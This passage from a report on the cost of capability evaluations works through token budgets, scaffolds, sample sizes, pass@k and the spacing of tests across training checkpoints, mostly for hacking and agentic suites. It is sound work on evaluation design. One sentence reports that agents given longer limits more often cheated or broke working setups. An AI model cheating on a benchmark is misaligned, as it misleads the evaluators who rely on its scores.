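Low token limits distort results most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The number of tokens grew as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI roughly estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week of work takes billions, but these figures rise faster than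 the fitted curve, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also measures the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models on its shorter hacking tasks, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI says the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure goes slightly beyond what was tested, but models still seem to handle longer tasks when given more tokens. AISI also found that newer models gained more from a higher token limit than older ones, and over the past year the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If later checkpoints of one model differ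 from earlier ones in the same way, a developer with a low token limit would underestimate how fast its model was improving, and might notice a new hacking ability several checkpoints late.

Other kinds of test respond differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. When an attempt's history grew too long, the model replaced it with a summary and carried on.

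| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

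The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the researchers used only twelve of its problems and the models' results varied a lot. The usual budgets on the two software benchmarks were already large, which explains some of the small gains. HealthBench scores barely rose even though the usual budget was tiny. One likely reason is that the model can't check a medical answer, whereas it can run a program or test whether an exploit works.

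The same paper includes earlier AISI data on hacking. On 71 short tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models on two simulated networks, also found no plateau. Even the largest budgets in these hacking tests therefore gave only a lower bound on what the models could do.

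Extra tokens or time can also be wasted. *Beyond Success Rate*, a 2026 paper on the cost of security tests, doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 and saw a gain of 0.9 points (interval −4.9 to +6.9). In *InferenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved an average speedup of 2.4 times with one hour, 3.4 times with two, and 3.2 times with eight. With longer limits, agents more often broke a working setup or cheated, and those attempts counted as no improvement. Rescoring Claude Opus 4.6 on the best working setup it had at any time in the two hours raised its average from 3.9 to 7.8. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should keep the best result of an attempt as well as the last one.

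Evaluators can set a high token limit without using that many tokens on every attempt. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model kept submitting the same answer. In the version where the model learned whether each answer was right, they also stopped at the first correct one. In that version, only 0.3% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro used all 30 million tokens, and 13% of those on TerminalBench used all 10 million. Evaluators can also reserve the highest limit for a few attempts. For several models, AISI averaged 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens and five with up to 100 million. Those attempts could use at most 650 million tokens per model, compared with 2 billion if all 20 had the higher limit.

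Irregular proposes choosing a token limit by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is so low that almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that fail anyway. AISI suggests choosing a limit near the point where the cost per success is lowest. That is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it seems less suitable for finding the most a model can do. In AISI's example, if every attempt ran to its limit, a success would take 40 million tokens at the 2 million limit and 167 million at the 50 million limit. The lower limit uses fewer tokens per success, but it would miss every task that needs more than 2 million tokens.

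### How the scaffold changes the bill

The scaffold determines how often the model runs and how much it reads each time. A simple scaffold might send a web page as text and ask for the next action. A more elaborate one might add a screenshot, then use separate calls to plan the action and check the result. If the elaborate scaffold makes three times as many calls and each call carries three times as many tokens, an attempt uses nine times as many tokens as it would with the simple one.

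The best-known example of such a difference changes the model as well as the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and solved 42% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40%. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of scaffolds, but the two models also have different prices. Hugging Face likewise cites the 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks in Exgentic, another study of agents, as evidence about scaffolds. But Exgentic combined five scaffolds with five models, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), so some of the spread may come from the models.

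Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more useful, but their results are mixed. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models with a general-purpose scaffold and with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons but was usually less accurate. On a set of software repair tasks, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the extra money did buy accuracy there. On short programming problems, however, an older paper, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), found that simple agents did better than elaborate ones at a fiftieth of the cost, according to Hugging Face's summary.

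A different prompt can sometimes improve results at no extra cost. *InferenceBench* tested one that told the agent to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record the outcomes and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. With the same two hours and the same GPU, Claude Opus 4.7's average speedup rose from 2.3 times to 8.6 times, and 11 of its 12 attempts passed the checks, up from 5. GPT-5.4 gained much less, going from 5.1 times to 5.5 times.

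In Exgentic's comparison of closed models, the choice of model explained more of the difference in performance than the choice of scaffold, though the scaffold still mattered for a given model. A developer testing its own checkpoints can't switch models, but it can adjust the scaffold and the budget. It makes sense for the developer to compare a few scaffolds on one of its own late checkpoints before paying for hundreds of rounds, because the best scaffold can depend on the model. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

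### Cheaper abilities and more expensive tests

In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though he was unsure that the trend would continue. He also expected that testing new models thoroughly would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

If a model needs $500 worth of tokens to carry out an attack, few people may try it. At the slowest price decline in Cottier's range, the same attack would cost about $56 a year later. Expensive tests on today's best models therefore give some warning of what many people will soon be able to afford. Cottier gives this as the reason to pay for them.

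Falling prices help the developer less than they help the attacker. An attacker can switch to a smaller model that matches last year's best, while a developer testing a checkpoint has to run that checkpoint. The tests also get longer. AISI had estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of hacking task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, or grows about sixfold a year. If evaluators lengthen their tasks to match, the relation between human time and tokens implies that each attempt will need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens every year. At a constant price per token, the cost per attempt would rise by the same factor. AISI's limits have gone from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and, for some tests, 100 million. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where a model rebuilds existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens.

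An unchanged test tends to get cheaper to run with newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that in four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve, with the largest savings on hacking tasks. But a test reveals little about a model that passes it easily. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite can no longer measure them well.

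### What one round of the worked case costs

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a round costs $50 for Suite A, $5,000 for Suite B and $100,000 for Suite C. An attempt in Suite B then costs $5, about three times as much as an average attempt on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and half as much as one of AISI's hacking attempts. An attempt in Suite C costs $500, more than any of the measured attempts above.

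Providers price input and output tokens separately, so the average price depends on the mix. In MLE-bench, about one token in ten was output. With that mix, September 2025 prices average $0.13 per million tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $2.17 for GPT-5 and $21 for Claude Opus 4.1. The $5 rate is a reasonable middle value for planning, but a developer with an expensive model could pay four times as much.

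The difference between new and repeated tokens matters even more. AISI's limits appear to include repeated tokens, which the worked case leaves out. McFadyen and colleagues treat 250 steps of SWE-Bench Pro as about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a step, which is far more than the number of new tokens an agent normally reads and writes in a step. At that rate, 50 million tokens last for about 780 steps. If each step adds 1,000 to 2,000 new tokens, the attempt has about 0.8 to 1.6 million new tokens in total. Counting only new tokens, as the worked case does, AISI's 50-million-token attempts are therefore about the size of those in Suite B.

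Repeated input is usually much cheaper than new input because of caching, which probably explains AISI's low costs. An attempt that used all 50 million tokens cost less than $60, or under $1.20 per million. For an outside tester, AISI's average of $10 per attempt may be the better guide to Suite B, and would raise the cost of a round from $5,000 to $10,000. If Suite C's 100 million tokens included repeated input, a round at AISI's rate would cost less than $24,000. With 100 million new tokens per attempt, Suite C is much larger than AISI's longest tests and is better suited to tasks that would take a person weeks.

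A developer running its own model pays for chips and electricity, while a list price also has to cover profit, idle machines and model development. The chip time estimated earlier for a model like DeepSeek-V3, priced at $2.50 per GPU-hour, gives a rough comparison.

| | List price at $5 per million tokens | GPU-hours at factor 5 | GPU cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | $50 | 3 | $8 |
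| Suite B | $5,000 | 310 | $775 |
| Suite C | $100,000 | 6,200 | $15,500 |

The GPU cost is less than a sixth of the list price, but it grows with the number of active weights. For a model with ten times as many active weights as DeepSeek-V3, a round of Suite C would cost about $155,000, more than the assumed list price. List prices can also change for commercial reasons. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, according to Kapoor and colleagues, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of that cut came from lower costs.

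When chips are scarce, the developer should also count the revenue the chips could have earned elsewhere. If a round uses GPUs that would otherwise have served customers paying list price for the same tokens, the company loses close to that price in sales. If the GPUs would have sat idle, the round costs little more than electricity.

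## How many tasks and attempts a usable result needs

How many tasks and attempts a developer needs depends on what it wants to know about a checkpoint. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, as in Suite B, are about enough to detect a 5-point improvement over an earlier checkpoint, but far too few to rule out an ability that shows up once in a hundred attempts.

### Measuring an average score

Suppose a checkpoint attempts each of n tasks k times, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed. With other tasks of the same kind, or new attempts at the same tasks, the score would come out slightly different. The standard error (SE) measures how much such scores typically vary. About 95% of the time, the true average lies within two standard errors of the measured score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variation into a part that comes from the tasks and a part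 that comes from the attempts:

SE² = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which is large when some tasks are much harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same task, averaged over all tasks. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding attempts shrinks only the term with k in it. Once that term is small, further attempts only give a more exact score on a set of tasks that may happen to be unusually easy or hard.

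If a model attempts each of 100 tasks once and passes half of them, it scores 50%. When attempts are scored pass or fail, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so their sum here is 0.25. The standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, so the true average is probably between 40% and 60%.

How much more attempts would help depends on how the 0.25 divides. If the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, all the variance is between tasks and repeating them changes nothing. If every task is a coin toss, ten attempts at each are as good as 1,000 tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that one simple distribution of success rates fits benchmark results well, and that distribution puts half of the variance between tasks and half between attempts. With that split and a success rate of 50%, Suite B's million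 tokens per attempt buy the following precision:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 million | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 million | 4.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 billion | 3.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 billion | 3.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 million | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 billion | 1.6 |

Running 200 tasks once each gives a slightly more precise average than running 100 tasks a hundred times each and uses a fiftieth of the tokens, but it requires writing 100 more tasks. On the same assumptions, the standard error is 0.7 points for Suite A, which has 5,000 questions, and 8.3 points for Suite C, which has 20 tasks.

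A large set of tasks can settle comparisons that a small one can't. In the CVE Rediscovery benchmark, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security. If the vulnerabilities are independent and each was tried once, the 8.3-point gap is about seven times its standard error. With 100 vulnerabilities, the same gap would be only 1.7 times its standard error and could easily be luck.

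For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, the developer doesn't need repeated attempts. The model assigns a probability to each answer, and using the correct answer's probability as the score removes the variation between attempts. Miller warns against reducing that variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Doing so can change the average score, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance between questions.

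### Tasks that share a source

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. Several hacking tasks may involve the same program or simulated network, and a model that understands it will tend to solve all of them. The suite then provides less information than the same number of independent tasks would. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent.

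Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well a standard survey statistics correction works on language models. If a suite has V tasks from each source, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between sources. For maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in a template, ρ was 0.74. For SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software repairs come from 12 code repositories, it was about 0.04.

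If Suite B's 100 tasks came from 20 programs with five tasks each, they would be as informative as about 87 independent tasks at the lower value of ρ and 25 at the higher one. In Qiu's experiments, scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when the problems shared ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two repositories were as informative as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

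A developer can estimate ρ from earlier results before paying for a new round of evaluations. Qiu used ten older systems' results on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the spread would grow for a typical new system, and the prediction was within 3% in most designs. A developer that has tested dozens of checkpoints has plenty of such results. Evaluators often seem to skip this kind of work. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

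### Comparing neighbouring checkpoints

A developer that tests many checkpoints usually wants to know whether the score has changed. If two checkpoints get different samples of tasks, one sample may happen to be easier, which affects the difference between their scores. Giving both checkpoints the same tasks and comparing the results task by task removes most of this problem, because a hard task is hard for both.

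What remains of the variation between tasks is ω², the variance of the real change in success rate from one task to another. If training makes every task 5 points easier, ω² is zero. If it makes some tasks much easier and others harder, ω² is large. Miller gives the number of tasks needed to detect a change of δ. For two checkpoints with the same number of attempts and the same variance between attempts, it is:

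n = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ_w²/k) ÷ δ²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of detecting a real change 80% of the time and raising a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the checkpoints get different tasks, 2σ_b² replaces ω².

Wang measured something close to ω² for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, the part of the standard error that came from the tasks was about a sixth of the part that came from the attempts, with one attempt per task. This makes ω² a thirty-sixth of 2σ_w². Two neighbouring checkpoints in a single run should be at least as similar as that. At a success rate of 50%, with the variance split evenly as before, detecting a 5-point change needs:

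| | Tasks needed, one attempt each | Tasks needed, ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each checkpoint | 1,570 | 864 |
| Same tasks, two fairly different models (correlation 0.5) | 1,178 | 471 |
| Same tasks, two similar checkpoints (Wang's ratio) | 807 | 101 |

Suite B is therefore almost exactly the right size to detect a 5-point change between similar checkpoints, and it uses 1 billion tokens per checkpoint. Extra attempts also help much more in this comparison than with an average score. With Wang's ratio, the variation between attempts is larger than the remaining variation between tasks until there are about 36 attempts per task.

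HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on it must differ by 11 percentage points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The example appears to contain an error, because its assumed correlation of 0.5 gives an ω² of 1/12, not 1/9, which lowers the number to 727. The recommendation is still reasonable for comparing different models, but a developer comparing its own checkpoints can use fewer questions. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does these calculations and includes a simulation for models that tend to succeed on the same questions.

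The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 1-point change takes about 25 times as many tasks as detecting a 5-point change. Suppose the score in the worked case climbs steadily from 0 to 50% over the 1,000 checkpoints, so that each checkpoint is only 0.05 points better than the one before. To detect that difference, Suite B would need about a million tasks and 10 trillion tokens a round, or 22% of the compute of pretraining. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can reveal a sudden jump, but to detect a gradual rise the developer has to compare checkpoints much further apart. Here, a gap of 100 checkpoints gives the 5-point difference that Suite B can detect.

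A developer that tests every checkpoint can also pool results from neighbouring checkpoints. Wang compared two training runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task at each checkpoint. The difference between the runs was 1.7 times its standard error, too small to be convincing. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 times. Pooling needs no extra attempts, but it blurs a sudden jump and may delay its detection by a few checkpoints.

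A smooth curve of scores over many checkpoints can look more reliable than it is. Every point comes from the same tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy for this model, the whole curve is too high, and you can't tell from its shape. This matters a lot if the developer's safety policy sets a threshold for the score, but little if the question is when the model improved.

### Finding a rare success

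For some dangerous abilities the average hardly matters. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run the model hundreds of times on a private copy and keep the one attempt that works. Evaluators therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, ten attempts have only a 9.6% chance of producing at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 attempts. The table shows the cost for a single task at Suite C's 100 million tokens per attempt and the assumed price of $5 per million tokens.

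| Chance per attempt | Chance of a success in ten attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 | 2.9 billion | $14,500 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 | 5.9 billion | $29,500 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 | 30 billion | $150,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,995 | 300 billion | $1.5 million |

Finding a 1-in-100 success on one long task thus takes 30 billion tokens, more than a whole round of Suite C. An outside tester might pay more than $150,000 for that many tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, 30 billion tokens cost about $336,000 if a tenth of them are output and repeated input gets no discount. Giving all 20 tasks in Suite C 300 attempts each would take 600 billion tokens a round, or 1.3% of pretraining compute.

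Often the model fails every attempt, and the developer wants to know how high its success rate could still be. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The rule gives a slightly high limit when n is small, such as 30% instead of the exact 26% for ten failures.

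So if the model fails all ten attempts at a task in Suite C, its true success rate on that task could still be one in four. The suite as a whole is more informative. If all 200 attempts fail, the average success rate over the 20 tasks is below about 1.5%. But an average that low is compatible with 19 impossible tasks and one that the model solves a quarter of the time. The chance of seeing at least one success in 200 attempts also depends on how the ability is spread across tasks. If the model has a 1% success rate on every task, the chance is 87%. If it has that rate on only one task and the rest are impossible, the chance is 9.6%.

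These limits apply only under the conditions of the test, and they assume that attempts are independent. If a fault in the sandbox makes a task impossible, 300 failures in a row are no more informative than one. Reading a few of the failed transcripts is a quick way to check for this.

A developer that has made more than k attempts can use all of them to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success. With c successes in n attempts, that share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 3 successes in 30 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 72%. Putting the measured success rate of 10% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 65%, and that formula underestimates pass@k on average.

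Error bars for pass@k need extra care. Qiu's correction for tasks with a shared source worked well for single-attempt scores but not for pass@16. When 100 maths problems came from ten templates, its 95% intervals for pass@16 contained the true score only 76% of the time.

### How many attempts developers make

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually clear about the number of attempts. Anthropic averaged most capability results over five attempts per task and used a different number for a few benchmarks.

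| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 25 | 12,500 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 15 | 1,335 |
| OpenRCA (finding the cause of software failures) | 335 | 3 | 1,005 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 | 5 | 990 |

Anthropic ran the Terminal-Bench attempts in three batches at different times, so that a slow or faulty period on its servers would not affect every attempt. It made fewer attempts with competitors' models, including 445 (five per task) with Gemini 3 Pro.

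Anthropic reported a pass@30 of about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Measuring pass@30 takes at least 30 attempts per task, and the measure is generous because a task the model solves one time in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. On CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, the same model succeeded in 66% of single attempts (pass@1). Comparing the two scores directly would exaggerate how much easier Cybench is.

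Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the same 89 tasks with only five attempts each and a budget of one million tokens per task, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Whether cutting attempts from 15 to five does any harm depends on how the result is used. For a model with Opus 4.6's score of 65%, and with the variance split evenly between and within tasks, the standard error of the average rises only from 3.7 to 3.9 points. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect between two similar checkpoints rises more, from 4.3 to 6.7 points. A model that fails all five attempts at a task could also plausibly have a success rate as high as 45% on it, compared with 18% after 15 failures.

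Five attempts are reasonable for a published average, but too few for a dangerous task that the model has never solved. The eight attempts at the RNA task in July 2026 are also few by that standard, although its graded score gives more information than a pass or fail. All these counts are for models that Anthropic had released or was about to release. In the agentic evaluations of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also made multiple attempts with each snapshot.

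### The shortage of long tasks

Adding tasks is the best way to make an average score more precise, but there are hardly any long tasks to add. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete, using 228 tasks with known or estimated human completion times. Only 5 of them take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. With five tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with one attempt per task, and it would still be about 16 points with unlimited attempts.

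Shorter agentic benchmarks are small as well, and some are shrinking. Terminal-Bench had 89 tasks in version 2.0 and 74 in version 3.0. Version 4.0 removed eight of those, revised twenty and added none, leaving 66, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Removing faulty tasks eliminates a source of error, but having fewer tasks makes the score less precise. With one attempt per task and a 50% success rate, going from 89 tasks to 66 raises the standard error from 5.3 to 6.2 percentage points.

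A developer that relies on a handful of long, very hard tasks may get convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, but it can't get equally convincing evidence that the model is safe. If a model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish, testers don't need to try 99 more networks to conclude that it can do such things. This is one defence of small suites. Wang accepts it for important unsolved problems but points out that models are expected to fail at these, and an expected failure reveals almost nothing. Once models succeed some of the time, the ordinary statistics apply again.

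Wang suggests getting more information out of each task. A long attempt may use 100 million tokens and produce a single pass or fail. If the evaluator also records which stages the model completed, such as finding the flaw, gaining access to the first machine and moving on to the next, a failed attempt at a late checkpoint can still show progress over a failed attempt at an early one. The stages of one attack are not independent tasks, because a model that never gets into the first machine can't try the second. Recording them adds some information about the model's progress on that network but very little about how it would do on other networks.

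## Repeating the round at every checkpoint

A developer that tests every checkpoint pays for a round each time it saves the model. A 90-day run that saves every two hours produces 1,080 checkpoints, and one that saves every 30 minutes produces 4,320.

### Checkpoints in published runs

The interval between checkpoints can change within a run. In the run that Lablup followed, the interval was usually 2.23 hours, but it rose to 3.32 hours when the model trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens and fell to 1.36 hours with sequences of 100,000. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, describes a program that copied the newest checkpoint to another machine about every two hours, or roughly 74 times in 148 hours of training.

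Developers of open models often measure the spacing between checkpoints in tokens instead of hours. For *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained 16 small models for research on how models learn. They saved each one every 2.1 billion tokens, with ten extra checkpoints near the start. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the checkpoint spacing for two newer open models, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B.

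| Run | Spacing | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup's 504-GPU run | 2.23 hours for most of the run | 523 in 55 days |
| Agaram 2.5B | About 2 hours | About 74 in 6 days |
| Pythia, each model | 2.1 billion tokens | 154 |
| OLMo 3 7B | About 4 billion tokens | About 1,400 |
| Apertus 8B | About 210 billion tokens | About 70 |

The last two rows count only released checkpoints, and the developers may have saved more. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as in the worked case, so evaluating every checkpoint in a run of that length could mean 70 rounds or 1,000.

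### The bill for 1,000 rounds

Multiplying the cost of one round by 1,000 gives the bill for the worked case:

| | Share of pretraining compute | Share of chip time at factor 5 | GPU-hours at factor 5 | GPU cost at $2.50 an hour | List price at $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3,100 | $7,750 | $50,000 |
| Suite B | 2.2% | 11% | 310,000 | $775,000 | $5 million |
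| Suite C | 44% | 220% | 6.2 million | $15.5 million | $100 million |

On the same chips, pretraining takes about 2.8 million GPU-hours and costs about $7 million. Suite A would add very little to that. Suite B would add about a ninth, which a developer might accept if it took the risks seriously. Suite C would need more than twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

These shares are T/(3D), the cost of one round, multiplied by the number of checkpoints. If the checkpoints are s training tokens apart, there are D/s of them, and the total share of pretraining compute is:

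T ÷ 3s

The ratio of testing compute to pretraining compute doesn't depend on the length of the run. Testing takes as much compute as pretraining when each round uses three times as many tokens as the model trains on between checkpoints. This break-even size is 45 billion tokens in the worked case, 12 billion at OLMo 3's checkpoint spacing, and 630 billion at Apertus's. Suite C would therefore take about 170% of pretraining compute at OLMo 3's spacing and about 3% at Apertus's.

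### Two claims about the cost

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues wrote in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023) that the costs of evaluating checkpoints "may even surpass those of pretraining", and cited Pythia. Hugging Face wrote in April 2026 that evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" for frontier models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Both claims can be true because they describe different tests on different models.

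Perlitz and colleagues studied HELM, a broad set of language tests from Stanford University. Running it took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours for each open model, and IBM reported that its Granite-13B model could need as many as 1,000. The largest Pythia model is about the same size, with 12 billion weights. It took 72,300 GPU-hours to train, or about 470 for each of its 154 checkpoints. At IBM's upper figure, running HELM on every checkpoint would take 154,000 GPU-hours, just over twice as many as training. For the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, testing every checkpoint would take more GPU-hours than training if each round took more than 3.3.

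Counting tokens gives a much lower figure. HELM's main tests have 65,000 examples. With three prompts for each and a generous 2,000 tokens per prompt, a round would use 390 million tokens, and 154 rounds would take about 7% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute. IBM's figure implies about 30 times as much compute. The gap is probably due to slow evaluation software at the time, although IBM's figure was an upper limit and may have included more tests. With efficient software, the claim would probably be false for HELM but true for long agentic tests. Running Suite C at every Pythia checkpoint would take about 340% of pretraining compute, even though models that small would fail nearly all of it.

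Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated every pretraining checkpoint on about 60 datasets, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). Over six months in 2023, evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs on one of the laboratory's two clusters but used only 0.8% of the GPU time, compared with 94% for pretraining. The tests the paper describes are short, such as small programming problems, so the result is a better guide to Suite A than to the agentic suites.

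Hugging Face's claim fits a single evaluation of a finished model. At the assumed list price, one round of Suite C costs 0.1 to 0.2% of the training bill for a model in that range. Repeating the round at 1,000 checkpoints would cost at most 0.1% of the training bill for Suite A, 5 to 10% for Suite B, and 100 to 200% for Suite C. Hugging Face also mentions benchmarks that cost tens of thousands of dollars per run. At $30,000 a run, testing 1,000 checkpoints on one of them would cost $30 million.

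Model size cancels out of these shares, so Pythia's share looks high mainly because each model trained on only 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth as many as in the worked case, but still has 154 checkpoints.

### Spacing the rounds by compute

With evenly spaced checkpoints, half of the rounds fall in the last doubling of training compute. In the worked case, the first 500 checkpoints cover about nine doublings, from 15 billion tokens to 7.5 trillion, and the other 500 cover one more. A developer could instead run one round per doubling, at checkpoints 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Ten doublings multiply compute by 1,024, so about ten rounds would cover a thousandfold increase. Ten rounds of Suite C would cost $1 million at list price and use 2.2% as much chip time as pretraining.

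Researchers who study how models learn often choose checkpoints by doubling the number of training steps each time. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses OLMo 3's checkpoints at 1,000 steps, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 1,024,000, then nine more before the first stage of training ends at step 1,413,814. Benchmark scores often rise by roughly similar amounts with each doubling, so a small sample of checkpoints can capture most of the curve.

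Doubling leaves a long gap between safety tests at the end of training. Between checkpoints 512 and 1,000, the developer would train for about 41 days without a test, just when the model is likely to be more capable than ever before. Such a gap could hide a change like the one seen in the Pythia models. Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on problems whose terms were common in the training data. A developer who tested at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on would have tested at step 64,000, just before the change, and not again until step 128,000.

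Hillebrandt (2023) argues in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* that the intervals between tests should shrink as a training run approaches the ability of the best existing model, because some abilities appear late and the model's error in predicting text may not reveal them. That seems sensible for cheap automatic tests, but running Suite C even at equal intervals costs more than the training.

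An early version of Anthropic's safety policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or every three months, whichever came sooner. In a 90-day run, the last fourfold rise takes about 67 days, so the three-month limit would not shorten the gap between tests.

### When a little compute adds a lot of ability

Spacing rounds by total compute works badly in post-training, where a model can gain skills quickly on little compute. Post-training took about 1.6% of the GPU-hours for EngGPT2, the small European model, which is about a fortieth of a doubling counted from the start of pretraining. A developer that ran one round per doubling would probably run none during post-training.

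One remedy is to restart the count at each stage. OLMo 3's second stage has 47,600 steps and its third has 11,921, far fewer than the first, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* samples each of them starting again from step 1,000. For reinforcement learning, a developer could test after 1% of the planned compute, then after 2%, 4% and so on, for a total of eight rounds including one at the end. An ability could still jump between two rounds, especially when the developer adds a new kind of training task, which is a good reason to run an extra round then.

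### Preparing unfinished models

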